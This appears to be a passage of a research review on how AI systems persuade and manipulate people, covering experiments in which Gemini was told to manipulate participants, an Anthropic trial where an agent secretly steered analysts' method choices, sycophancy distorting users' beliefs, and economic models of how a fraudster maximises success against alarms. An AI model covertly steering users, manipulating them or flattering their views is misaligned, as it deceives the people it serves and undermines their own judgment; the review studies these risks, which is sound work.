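It is less clear why the AI beat the canvassers. Participants rated the AI higher on everything the researchers asked about, including empathy. The gap was largest, at 15 points on a 100-point scale, for how much their partner had helped them plan to act. But participants also rated the AI higher on tactics it had no instructions to use, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who feel convinced may rate their partner highly on everything. The researchers didn't repeat their test of an AI slowed to human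 typing speed, so we don't know whether the AI's lead in fundraising depends on how much it writes, as its lead in changing opinions seems to.

The decision to donate had to last only until the end of the survey. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect.

### Covert goals in policy, finance and health

Many people are glad to give to charity or sign a petition. In Google DeepMind's manipulation studies, Akbulut and colleagues looked at a wider range of decisions. They had Gemini 3 Pro try to move participants towards one side of a choice, and instructed it either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive. The control group read one-sided cards instead.

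In the public-policy studies, participants chose whether to support a proposal, such as replacing farm subsidies in India with direct payments. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. The funds, supplements and charities were all invented, but participants didn't know this when they made their decisions.

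Each study ended with two chances to act. Participants could make a commitment in principle, and they could use some of their own bonus. The percentages below are calculated from the raw counts, with participants from the UK, the US and India combined.

| Act | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: agree to sign a petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Policy: donate from the bonus | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
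| Finance: ask to see a financial adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Finance: stake an extra bonus on the chosen plan | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Health: ask to see a health adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Health: trade part of the bonus for a trial | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

Compared with the cards, the AI significantly increased two of the six acts, signing the petition and staking the bonus, by about 5 to 10 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on either act in the health studies. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on medical topics made it less engaging, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than in the other domains. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, which may have made the AI's effect look smaller.

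Opinions changed more than actions. Among participants who initially preferred the other fund, 35% switched sides after reading the cards, compared with 65% after talking with the AI instructed to manipulate them. This difference of 30 percentage points is three times the difference in the share of people who staked their bonus.

Even the finance result isn't clear evidence that the AI got people to act on its advice. Participants staked the bonus on whatever plan they had settled on, including plans that went against that advice. The stake therefore measures how willing people were to back their own decision, and ten minutes of discussing an investment could increase that whichever way they decided. Asking to see an adviser is an even odder measure of successful manipulation, because outside an experiment, someone manipulating an investor would usually want to keep them away from a professional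 who might spot the problem.

Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and the US to take both actions in the policy and health studies, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. This may be another case of actions not following changes in opinion, or participants in India may simply have been readier to say yes. The comparison combines people who talked with the AI and people who only read cards, so it doesn't show that the AI was better at manipulating participants in India.

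### Do manipulative tactics produce actions?

In the policy conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and attacks on another group of people.

The additional manipulation seems to have had little effect on what people did. People were slightly more likely to take each of the six actions after talking with the manipulative version, but the largest difference was 2.4 percentage points and none was statistically significant. The manipulation did sometimes affect opinions. In the health studies, 55% of the participants who initially disagreed with the AI changed their preference after talking with the manipulative version, compared with 41% for the version told not to deceive. Yet the two groups were about equally likely to spend their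 bonus on a trial of the supplement.

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether conversations containing a particular cue were more successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour. Attacks on an out-group, and attempts to make people distrust sources such as the news media, were associated with more change in beliefs. The researchers ran many of these comparisons without correcting for the risk that some would be significant by chance.

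We can't conclude that appeals to fear and guilt backfire, because a model may turn to them when it is already failing to persuade someone. That person's reluctance would then explain both the tactic and the failure. To test whether the appeals themselves backfire, researchers would need to assign individual cues at random. The petition experiments came close to this. One of their eight strategies was meant to arouse moral outrage, and it increased signing about as much as the others did.

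Both versions of Gemini had covert goals, so the DeepMind studies also do not show how well an AI would have done if it had stated its aim.

### What cheap and harmless acts leave open

Everything participants did in these experiments was quick and required little sacrifice. They gave a name and an email address, or some pence from a bonus the researchers had just added to their pay. In the investment task, UK participants who staked their £1 could double it, keep it or lose half, so they would come out ahead on average if doubling and halving were equally likely.

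No participant had to act seriously against their own interests, and ethics rules make it unlikely that any will in a future experiment. Akbulut and colleagues say that researchers cannot justify causing real harm to participants. Evidence about acts such as emptying a savings account or handing over an employer's data will have to come mainly from simulations and from real cases, in which human manipulators have sometimes got people to do far more than sign something.

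The effects are probably weaker when the act is difficult or would harm the target. Sheeran and Webb found that intentions are less likely to lead to action when the act is difficult, and the target has more chances to reconsider an act with several steps. Most of the extra signatures also came from people who already supported the cause, whereas very few people are already inclined to ruin themselves.

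On the other hand, many damaging acts are easy to carry out. Typing a password takes less time than signing a petition. Knowing the likely consequences would normally stop someone, but a persuader can lie about them. An employee who believes that the IT department needs the password to fix a fault thinks they are doing something easy and helpful. The petition experiments might therefore be a better guide to how a deceived person will act than the real consequences would suggest, provided that the person keeps believing the lie, which none of these experiments tested.

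Extrapolating to rarer acts is also difficult because the prediction depends on whether a conversation adds percentage points or multiplies the odds. In the DeepMind studies, about one in ten people who had only read the cards did even the least popular of the six acts. Suppose that only one person in a thousand would do some self-damaging act unprompted. If a conversation added 20 percentage points, as it roughly did for petitions, about 20% of people would do it. If it instead multiplied the odds by 3.9, which is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 30%, fewer than 0.4% would. Both rules fit the petition result equally well, but their predictions for the harmful act differ about fiftyfold.

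## Influence through advice and shared work

The persuaders in the petition and fundraising experiments were strangers to their targets and had a few minutes to persuade them. But many people now work alongside an AI system for hours and ask it what to do. If an accountant's AI assistant sorts the invoices and recommends which ones to pay, it can influence a payment without winning an argument, because the accountant already wants its opinion.

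### Fifty analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a randomised trial of this kind of influence. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption by asking 50 specialists in causal inference (using statistics to work out what caused what) to do a realistic analysis with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. The analysts had to estimate whether an advisory programme had made the farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, and then recommend extending or ending the programme.

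The work in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) involved four choices of method, each with two options that a competent analyst could defend. One choice was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and another was whether to assess all the cooperative's farms or only some. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

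The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They picked an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative, whereas the larger of the two petition effects was 19.7 percentage points. However, the analysts were choosing between two sound methods and had little reason to resist either.

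A persuader might need one particular analyst to go along with all four choices. If the choices were independent, the chance of that would be 0.86⁴, or about 55%. The actual chance is probably somewhat higher, since a person who defers once is likely to defer again.

In many cases the agent had no opposing view to overcome. A German account of the trial, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side. In 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent person might choose the other option. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of the first number or proposal to pull later judgements towards it. The Transmitter describes an experiment, from long before AI agents existed, in which researchers altered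 the listing prices of houses and experienced estate agents anchored to those prices as heavily as undergraduates did.

When analysts chose a method before the agent gave its view, they changed their choice in 60% of cases if it disagreed and in 6% if it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Few would have changed their minds anyway, so the agent's disagreement accounts for most of the changes. But if the agent spoke first in 77% of the 200 choices of method, the analysts went first in only about 46, and the agent would have disagreed in roughly half of those. With so few cases, the true rate behind the 60% could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

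### Why the final recommendation moved less

A fifth coin flip determined which final recommendation the agent favoured. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts recommended extending the programme when the agent favoured extending it, and 36% did when it favoured the alternative. In the main analysis, the effect was 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

By that stage the analysts had a numerical result and a threshold for how effective the programme had to be. An analyst whose estimate fell below the threshold could follow the agent's advice to extend the programme only by contradicting their own analysis. Analysts had no such constraint when they chose a measure of productivity. The agent's preference may have made analysts more willing to recommend against their own estimate, but that effect of 23 percentage points could also have been due to chance.

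The estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations using only the preferences they had assigned to the agent on those choices, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. So the 17 percentage points cover only the agent's last piece of advice, not any influence it had already had on the numbers.

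The coin flips also meant that the agent's preferences often pulled the estimate in opposite directions. Someone who wanted the programme extended could have the agent favour whichever options produced a high estimate. The trial didn't test this, but it would probably work better than recommending an extension at the end. An AI assistant that can't talk an accountant into paying a suspicious £9,000 invoice might still get it paid by suggesting, weeks earlier, that only invoices above £10,000 need checking.

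### What the trial leaves uncertain

The researchers gave the agent strong preferences. An ordinary agent might push less hard, but it would not be neutral. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no assigned preferences.

The study used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These limitations seem unlikely to account for an effect of 72 percentage points, but the effect could be quite different for experts working in their own field.

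More important, neither option was clearly wrong, so we can't infer that 86% of analysts would follow an agent into an obvious mistake, let alone a harmful act. Some evidence about wrong advice comes from a different setting. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments in which Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro gave 3,132 people difficult questions and deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Participants could always say that they didn't know, but they did so much less often when they saw the suggestions, and their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI. Paying them for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. So people follow wrong advice when they can't easily tell that it is wrong. An accountant looking at a strange invoice is in a better position, because they can telephone the supplier to check it.

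### Arguing back less

The analysts' reluctance to ask for the other side may have something to do with how people see AI. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot, and others believed they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote the replies in both cases, and the researchers had told it to argue against the participant's initial view. People who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

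In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many thought it couldn't really hold opinions, or that its position was hard-coded. There is little point in telling a partner why it is wrong if it can't change its mind, and Tomaino thinks people who don't defend their position are more likely to drop it.

Only the participants' belief about their partner differed, so that belief must have caused the difference in persuasion. It is harder to be sure that people were persuaded because they argued less, since someone who is already half convinced also has less to argue about. People also lose nothing by changing their minds about exercise times, but they may well argue with a machine if agreeing would cost them money.

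AI models sometimes stick to their answers when people challenge them. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees tried to check a model's suggestions for a business case. The model defended its answer more strongly the harder they challenged it. In other settings, chatbots give way very easily.

### Advice in everyday life

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) measured how often people act on a chatbot's personal advice. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of this group said they had followed its advice. Giving the model personal details about the participant raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%.

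Those percentages are less striking when compared with the control group's. Participants in that group chatted with the AI about their hobbies, and 59.5% of them also said they had followed its advice, so the difference is about 16 percentage points. Nobody checked what participants actually did, and the AI probably sometimes advised them to do things they already had in mind.

People also followed advice when the stakes were high. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice, and the rate was also above 60% for advice that was costly or hard to reverse. We can't tell whether they would have followed harmful advice, because the researchers' software replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. In the long run, people who received advice were no better off than those who had talked about their hobbies.

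An experiment with real money gave a different result. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant and some got no advice. People found the AI considerably more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they pledged an average of £25.80 after talking with the AI, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

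The AI had no instructions to favour any particular amount. When the researchers asked the model directly to make the decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it suggested giving £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. It also endorsed what the user was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. An adviser that goes along with the user has little influence over the decision, however much the user trusts it. Anthropic's trial probably had different results largely because its agent had a side to argue for. The kind of decision may matter too, since most people have some idea of how much they want to give away, while the analysts often had no view until the agent offered one.

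### Signs of harm in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often ordinary users come to regret relying on an AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, used software to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for disempowerment, its term for an interaction that leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit their own values.

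Conversations with a severe potential for distorting someone's beliefs made up 0.076% of the total. There were signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their values in 0.018%, or about 270 conversations. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice have little reason to tell it. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development. The risk was also higher among users who were emotionally attached to the AI, which is a particular concern with companion chatbots.

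Some users asked the model for complete romantic messages. It supplied the wording, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Users appeared to send the messages almost unchanged, then came back for the next one. A few later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Yet users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to others, so developers who rely on user ratings would be unlikely to notice the problem.

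This is good evidence that people let an AI script actions that matter to them, but much weaker evidence that an AI can choose the action. When beliefs became distorted, the most common cause was that the model agreed with what the user already thought, and users often sought that agreement. A user whose suspicions are encouraged in this way may do great harm, but without carrying out anyone else's plan.

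### When following advice is reasonable

TecnoAndroid objects that accepting a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. The analysts could defend their choices well, since they were new to the subject, the options they accepted were sound, and there was little to gain from debating each one at length. According to Mediafax, they finished in a median of 65 minutes, and 3 of the 50 made serious errors. Another 11 analysts, who chose to work without AI, took 90 minutes, and 6 of them made serious errors. The second group had less experience, so the difference may not be due to the agent, but there is no sign that it made the work worse.

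*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. This reluctance offers limited protection, because a capable model can often find a good justification for either side. The agent in Anthropic's trial did so for whichever option the coin selected.

Deferring to a tool is harder to justify when the person's judgment is more accurate than the tool's output. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it.

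The objection is probably right that the analysts were sensible to take the agent's advice, but that doesn't settle who controlled the result. Whoever set the agent's preferences decides what it will advise, and has more influence the more sensible it is to trust the agent.

Reasonable trust differs from manipulation mainly in whether the advice depends on the merits of the case. A good doctor recommends a drug because of the patient's symptoms and would recommend a different one if the symptoms were different. The agent recommended whichever method a coin flip picked, unless the data clearly ruled that method out. Its arguments were honest, and the analysts were right to weigh them. But an analyst who took the recommendation itself as evidence that one method was better was mistaken, and on Noggle's account manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Akbulut and colleagues would also deny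 that this was rational persuasion, because the agent hid its aim.

One test is whether the person would still follow the advice if they knew how the adviser reached it. Analysts who learned about the coin flip might keep the same method because it was defensible, but the agent's recommendation would no longer be a reason to prefer it. An accountant who learned that a fraudster had told the assistant to recommend paying an invoice would stop the payment.

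Nobody can apply this test from inside the conversation, because an honest adviser and a secretly directed one can send the same message. KIberblick reports that the researchers suggest having the agent give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's own assessment before offering one. Either would probably reduce accidental influence, but someone using the agent to steer the accountant would leave these features out. So the accountant would have to write down their own view first and ask for the case against the payment themselves.

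## A simple model of information, time and alarm

An accountant who knows that an adviser wants a payment made can allow for this when weighing the advice. Economists have worked out how much a persuader can influence a target who makes this allowance perfectly. Their model leaves out fear, fatigue and misplaced trust, so it gives a baseline for what evidence alone can achieve.

### The prosecutor and the judge

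*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must report his findings honestly, but he chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run. The judge knows what he chose and why. She is "Bayesian", meaning she revises her beliefs by the standard rule of probability.

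With no investigation, the judge always acquits, and with a perfectly accurate one, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that a finding of guilt is right only half the time, but that is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 are guilty.

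No other design would produce more convictions. In the model, *m* is the target's starting belief, *t* is the belief at which they will act, and *p* is the chance that they act.

1. Before seeing the evidence, the target can't expect it to push their belief in a particular direction, or they would have moved already. Their possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must therefore average out to *m*.
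2. Whenever the target acts, their belief is at least *t*, so these cases contribute at least *p* × *t* to the average.
3. The remaining cases can't contribute less than zero.
4. So *p* × *t* can't exceed *m*, and *p* can't exceed *m*/*t*.

For the judge, that limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The prosecutor reaches it by leaving her exactly at the threshold when she convicts and certain of innocence when she acquits.

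The prosecutor's investigation does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. She would be right about 70 defendants in 100 if she acquitted everyone, and with the investigation she is also right about 70 (30 of the 60 convictions and all 40 acquittals).

The limit is much lower for an act the target has good reason to avoid. Suppose an accountant thinks an unexpected invoice has a 5% chance of being genuine and will pay only if at least 95% sure. No honest selection of evidence can get the invoice paid more than about 5.3% of the time, and at that rate 95% of the invoices paid would be genuine. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms its targets, the targets may not be fully rational.

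### What knowing the target is worth

Now suppose the persuader doesn't know how much convincing the target needs. The starting belief is still 0.3, but the threshold is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8. Kamenica and Gentzkow extend their method to cases like this by averaging over the possible targets.

| Evidence designed to reach | Target who needs 50% | Target who needs 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
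| A belief of 50% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| A belief of 80% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Whatever this target needs | 60% | 37.5% | 48.75% |

Only a persuader who knows the target can use the last row. One who doesn't can get the target to act at most 37.5% of the time. The target's beliefs after persuasion must average 0.3, the starting belief, so the persuader can raise the belief to 0.5 at most 60% of the time (0.3 / 0.5), or to 0.8 at most 37.5% of the time (0.3 / 0.8). At 0.5 the target has a half chance of acting, which makes the overall chance 30%. At 0.8 either type of target acts, so the overall chance is 37.5%. A design that sometimes aims for 0.5 and sometimes for 0.8 does no better.

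Knowing the target is therefore worth 11.25 percentage points here. The whole gain comes from the easier target, because an uninformed persuader uses stronger evidence than that target requires. If the two thresholds were 0.5 and 0.55, the gain would be less than 3 points. Information about the target is valuable when people differ a lot in ways that matter to the persuader but that a stranger can't see.

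Even the informed persuader fails slightly more than half the time, because knowing the threshold lets it judge how much evidence is enough but doesn't make the evidence any stronger.

A persuader could try to learn the threshold by asking the target. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) studies a persuader who asks targets about themselves and fits the evidence to their answers. When the target has only two options and the payoffs take a simple linear form, as they do in the example, asking is no better for the persuader than giving everyone the same evidence.

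The reason is that an easily persuaded target does better by pretending to be hard to persuade. A judge who admits to a threshold of 50% gets the investigation after which she is right 70% of the time. If she claims to need 80%, she gets a stricter one and is right 92.5% of the time. Kolotilin and colleagues show in a supplement that the result does not always hold when there are more than two options. An accountant who can pay, refuse or telephone the supplier might therefore reveal something useful to the persuader by answering.

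This protection also depends on the target realising why the persuader is asking. Someone chatting with a friendly assistant may mention a backlog or an impatient manager without suspecting that the assistant will use this information. A persuader can also learn such things from public posts, which the target wrote for other readers.

### How manipulation breaks the assumptions

The limit of *m*/*t* applies to people who "understand how information is generated" (Kamenica, 2019) and respond to it rationally. A persuader can exceed the limit through manipulation that makes either condition false. If the judge wrongly believed that the investigation was impartial and always accurate, the prosecutor could make it point to guilt every time, and the judge would convict all 100 defendants. Similarly, an employee who believes that a password request comes from the IT department doesn't account for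 a fraudster's reasons for sending it.

Fear and pressure can lower the target's threshold for acting without changing the target's belief. A clerk who is too frightened to check an invoice may pay it while still doubting that it is genuine. Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude threats and payments from their model because these change what the target stands to gain or lose.

The model also assumes that the persuader is committed, meaning that he can't change or hide a result once the investigation is over. This is reasonable for a drug trial whose design the company must register in advance. A manipulator who lies has no such commitment, which puts him at a disadvantage against a wary target. If the prosecutor could invent findings, he would report guilt every time, so the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader facing a rational target never does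 better without commitment.

So the freedom to lie can raise the persuader's success rate from 60% to 100% if the judge doesn't know about it, or lower it to zero if the judge does. Real targets are usually between these two cases, since they know that some messages are fraudulent but not which ones.

A persuader who does no more than necessary also leaves the target easy to dissuade. The judge convicts when her belief in guilt is exactly 0.5, so even slight contrary evidence would change her verdict. If the accountant can't release a payment until the next morning, the persuader needs a safety margin in case contrary evidence arrives overnight. Aiming for a belief of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would lower the best possible success rate from 60% to 50%.

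### Lies that may be caught

*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) finds that a persuader who can commit to a strategy lies more when the target has some chance of catching each lie. Suppose again that *m* is 0.3 and *t* is 0.5. Without checking, the persuader lies in 30 of the 70 unfavourable cases. If a fact-checker catches 30% of lies, the persuader lies in about 43 cases, and 30 of those lies still get through. The target also has more reason to trust a claim that the checker hasn't flagged, so the persuader still succeeds 60% of the time.

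This works until the checker catches about 57% of lies, at which point the persuader is already lying in all 70 unfavourable cases. Better detection reduces the persuader's success and helps the target only beyond that point.

Detection is more powerful in other models. According to Min and Ederer, Dziuda and Salas found in 2018 that a persuader without commitment lies less when lies are detectable. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) considers a persuader without commitment whose interests partly match the target's. Such a persuader may tell the truth every time, even if the target would catch fewer than half of any lies, because the target can respond to a caught lie in a way the persuader dislikes. This is encouraging for advice from a mildly biased expert, but it doesn't apply to a fraudster who wants only the payment, because the fraudster doesn't share enough of the target's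 interests.

Persuaders can also choose claims that are harder to check. In an experiment described in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, participants who could build a reputation over several rounds replaced lies that the other side could later detect with lies they could deny. In the model in *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection*, where checking is costly, the target randomly checks some precise claims but never vague ones. A detector that looks only for false statements would also miss paltering, which misleads people with true ones.

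In Min and Ederer's model, a persuader who is caught lying loses only the benefit of that lie. But a clerk who catches a fraudster lying may also refuse further contact and call the security team, so the fraudster loses every later chance as well.

### Many contacts and a chance of alarm

A second model uses invented numbers to illustrate how much those lost chances matter. It does not estimate any real persuader's success.

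Suppose each contact with the target succeeds with chance *s*. If it fails, there is a chance *q* that someone raises an alarm and ends the attempt for good. Otherwise the persuader can try again. The chance that a contact neither succeeds nor sets off an alarm is

*r* = (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*).

The persuader gets a second contact with chance *r*, a third with chance *r*², and so on. Each contact that takes place succeeds with chance *s*, so the chance of success within *n* contacts is

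*s* + *sr* + *sr*² + … + *sr*ⁿ⁻¹ = *s*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*).

With *s* at 2% and *q* at 5%, *r* is 0.98 × 0.95, or 0.931. The table compares this case with three others.

| Success per contact | Alarm after a failure | 1 contact | 10 contacts | 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% |
| 2% | 5% | 2% | 14.8% | 29.0% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 2% | 16.4% | 44.5% |
| 4% | 5% | 4% | 27.4% | 45.5% |

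The 5% alarm rate lowers the chance of success by only 3.5 percentage points over ten contacts, but by two-thirds over a hundred. Further contacts soon add little, because the chance of success can never exceed *s*/(1 − *r*), which is 29.0% here, and it already reaches 28.2% after 50 contacts.

The last two rows compare doubling the persuader's success rate with halving its alarm rate. Doubling the success rate helps far more in an attempt lasting ten contacts, but the two changes help about equally over a hundred contacts.

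More time can therefore change which approach works best. Suppose a pushy persuader has a 4% chance of success per contact and a 20% chance of causing alarm after each failure, while for a gentle persuader both figures are 1%. Over ten contacts, the pushy persuader has a 16.0% chance of success and the gentle one 9.2%. Over a hundred, the pushy persuader's chance rises only to 17.2%, while the gentle one's rises to 43.5%.

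The same formula applies when each contact is with a different person, as with the ten clerks who each had a 20% chance of giving way. If every clerk who refuses has a 50% chance of warning all the others, the persuader's chance of success falls from about 89% to about 33%.

These results depend on the contacts being independent and equally likely to succeed. Those conditions can't hold for a perfectly rational target who knows the persuader's strategy. For such a target, the limit of *m*/*t* covers the whole series of messages, however long, because the proof depends only on what the target believes when they act. The 86.7% in the table applies to a target who might give way on any given day, perhaps because they are tired or distracted.

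Even with ordinary people, the assumption could be badly wrong. A 2% success rate might mean that one target in fifty gives in immediately and the rest never will, in which case a hundred contacts with the same target achieve no more than one. The persuader could also do better than the assumption implies, if each conversation builds trust and makes the next more likely to succeed.

The alarm also has to end the attempt. If a fraudster can return under a new name after each alarm and the clerk is no more suspicious than before, the fraudster has nearly the same chances as one who never sets off an alarm. On the other hand, the formula counts an attempt as successful once the target acts, even though a bank that becomes suspicious an hour later may still stop the payment.

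## What knowing the target adds

In the judge example, a persuader who knew how much evidence the target needed succeeded about 11 percentage points more often than one who didn't. Whether a real persuader gains as much depends on what it can find out about the target and whether that helps it choose a better message.

### Levels of information

Someone trying to get an accountant to release a payment might have any of the following.

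| Information | What the persuader knows about the accountant |
|---|---|
| None | Only an email address |
| Demographics | Age, sex, education and political affiliation |
| Public posts | A complaint about new payment software, colleagues' names, holiday dates |
| Private history | Old emails, medical or bank records, months of chats with an AI assistant |
| Live feedback | The accountant's replies during the attempt, and perhaps their pulse |
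| Full information | How the accountant would respond to any message at any moment |

A persuader doesn't have to collect these kinds of information in order. A stranger who knows nothing in advance gets live feedback as soon as the accountant replies. Many personalisation experiments have used only demographics, which a survey can collect in a minute but reveal little about any one person.

### The 81% figure

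In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people each spend about ten minutes debating GPT-4 or another participant on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Software assigned opponents and sides at random, so people often argued for a position they didn't hold. Some opponents, both human and AI, received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

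The odds that people ended up agreeing more with GPT-4's side were 48.7% higher when it had the six facts than when it didn't. With the facts, the odds were also 81.2% higher than for a human opponent who lacked them, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the information because the opponent also changes.

Salvi and colleagues first reported that this smaller difference was statistically significant, but they withdrew the claim in their *Author Correction* (September 2026) after tracing it to a calculation error. If the facts made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, not the 4% they first calculated. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher, so the true effect could be zero or very large. Only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, which is too few to tell which.

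Human debaters who received the six facts did no better than those who didn't. GPT-4's writing was also very similar with and without the facts on measures such as tone and analytical language, although its arguments may have differed.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless cites the 81.2% figure as the advantage of a persuader with personal information over one without it, and says there is a consensus that personalisation is decisive. The experiment it describes could not have revealed this mistake, because everyone who read a persuasive text from an AI read a personalised one.

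### Tailored messages against good generic ones

Two years earlier, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested 200-word messages written by GPT-4 on four policy issues, including support for NATO and sanctions on China. Some readers received a message tailored to as many as nine attributes they had reported about themselves. Others received one tailored to attributes they didn't have, or a generic one. The table gives the average effect on opinions across the four issues.

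| Message | Effect against control (points) |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.2 |
| Tailored to the reader's real attributes | 4.8 |
| Tailored to the wrong attributes | 3.1 |

Correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from generic or wrongly tailored ones. But generic messages were significantly more persuasive than wrongly tailored ones, so a persuader with bad information may be worse off than one with none. Messages tailored to nine attributes were about as persuasive as messages tailored to one.

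Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may appeal to almost everyone. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have been bad at tailoring and written for a stereotype of, say, a young Democrat. A more capable model might do better. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their result doesn't show that personalisation is ineffective.

The much larger *Levers* experiments gave models more revealing information. In one version, the model could see how strongly a participant agreed with a position and read the participant's explanation of why. In two others, the researchers added nine demographic and political facts and used all of this to train either the persuader or the reward model that selected its replies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no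 method added more than one point in any experiment. The effect is probably real but only about a twentieth of the 8.3 points that models achieved with a basic instruction to persuade.

However, the models without this information still talked with people for several exchanges. People who oppose a policy will often say why, so these experiments mostly compared knowing a person's reasons at the start with learning them during the conversation. Knowing them in advance could help more when the persuader can send only one email.

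### Why the experiments disagree

Other researchers have found clearer benefits. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), which covers seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total, ChatGPT's messages were more influential when they matched the reader's psychological profile than when they weren't personalised. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the conflict with the *Levers* result partly to differences in how researchers define and carry out personalisation. Personality may also be more useful to a persuader than demographics. Knowing that an accountant is anxious suggests how to word a message, but knowing that they are 45 is harder to use.

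The choice of comparison also matters, because personalisation would have looked more effective if Hackenburg and Margetts had compared only correct tailoring with incorrect tailoring. On NATO, the correctly tailored messages beat the wrongly tailored ones by 4.7 points, a statistically significant difference, but the generic message beat both. An experiment that compares only correct and incorrect tailoring may be measuring how much incorrect tailoring weakens a message.

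Some experiments also measure how persuasive people find a message instead of whether it persuades them. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes two studies, with 440 and 804 people, that used real political adverts from Facebook. Participants rated adverts as more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness to experience, a personality trait. People may like an advert that suits them without changing their minds about the policy it promotes.

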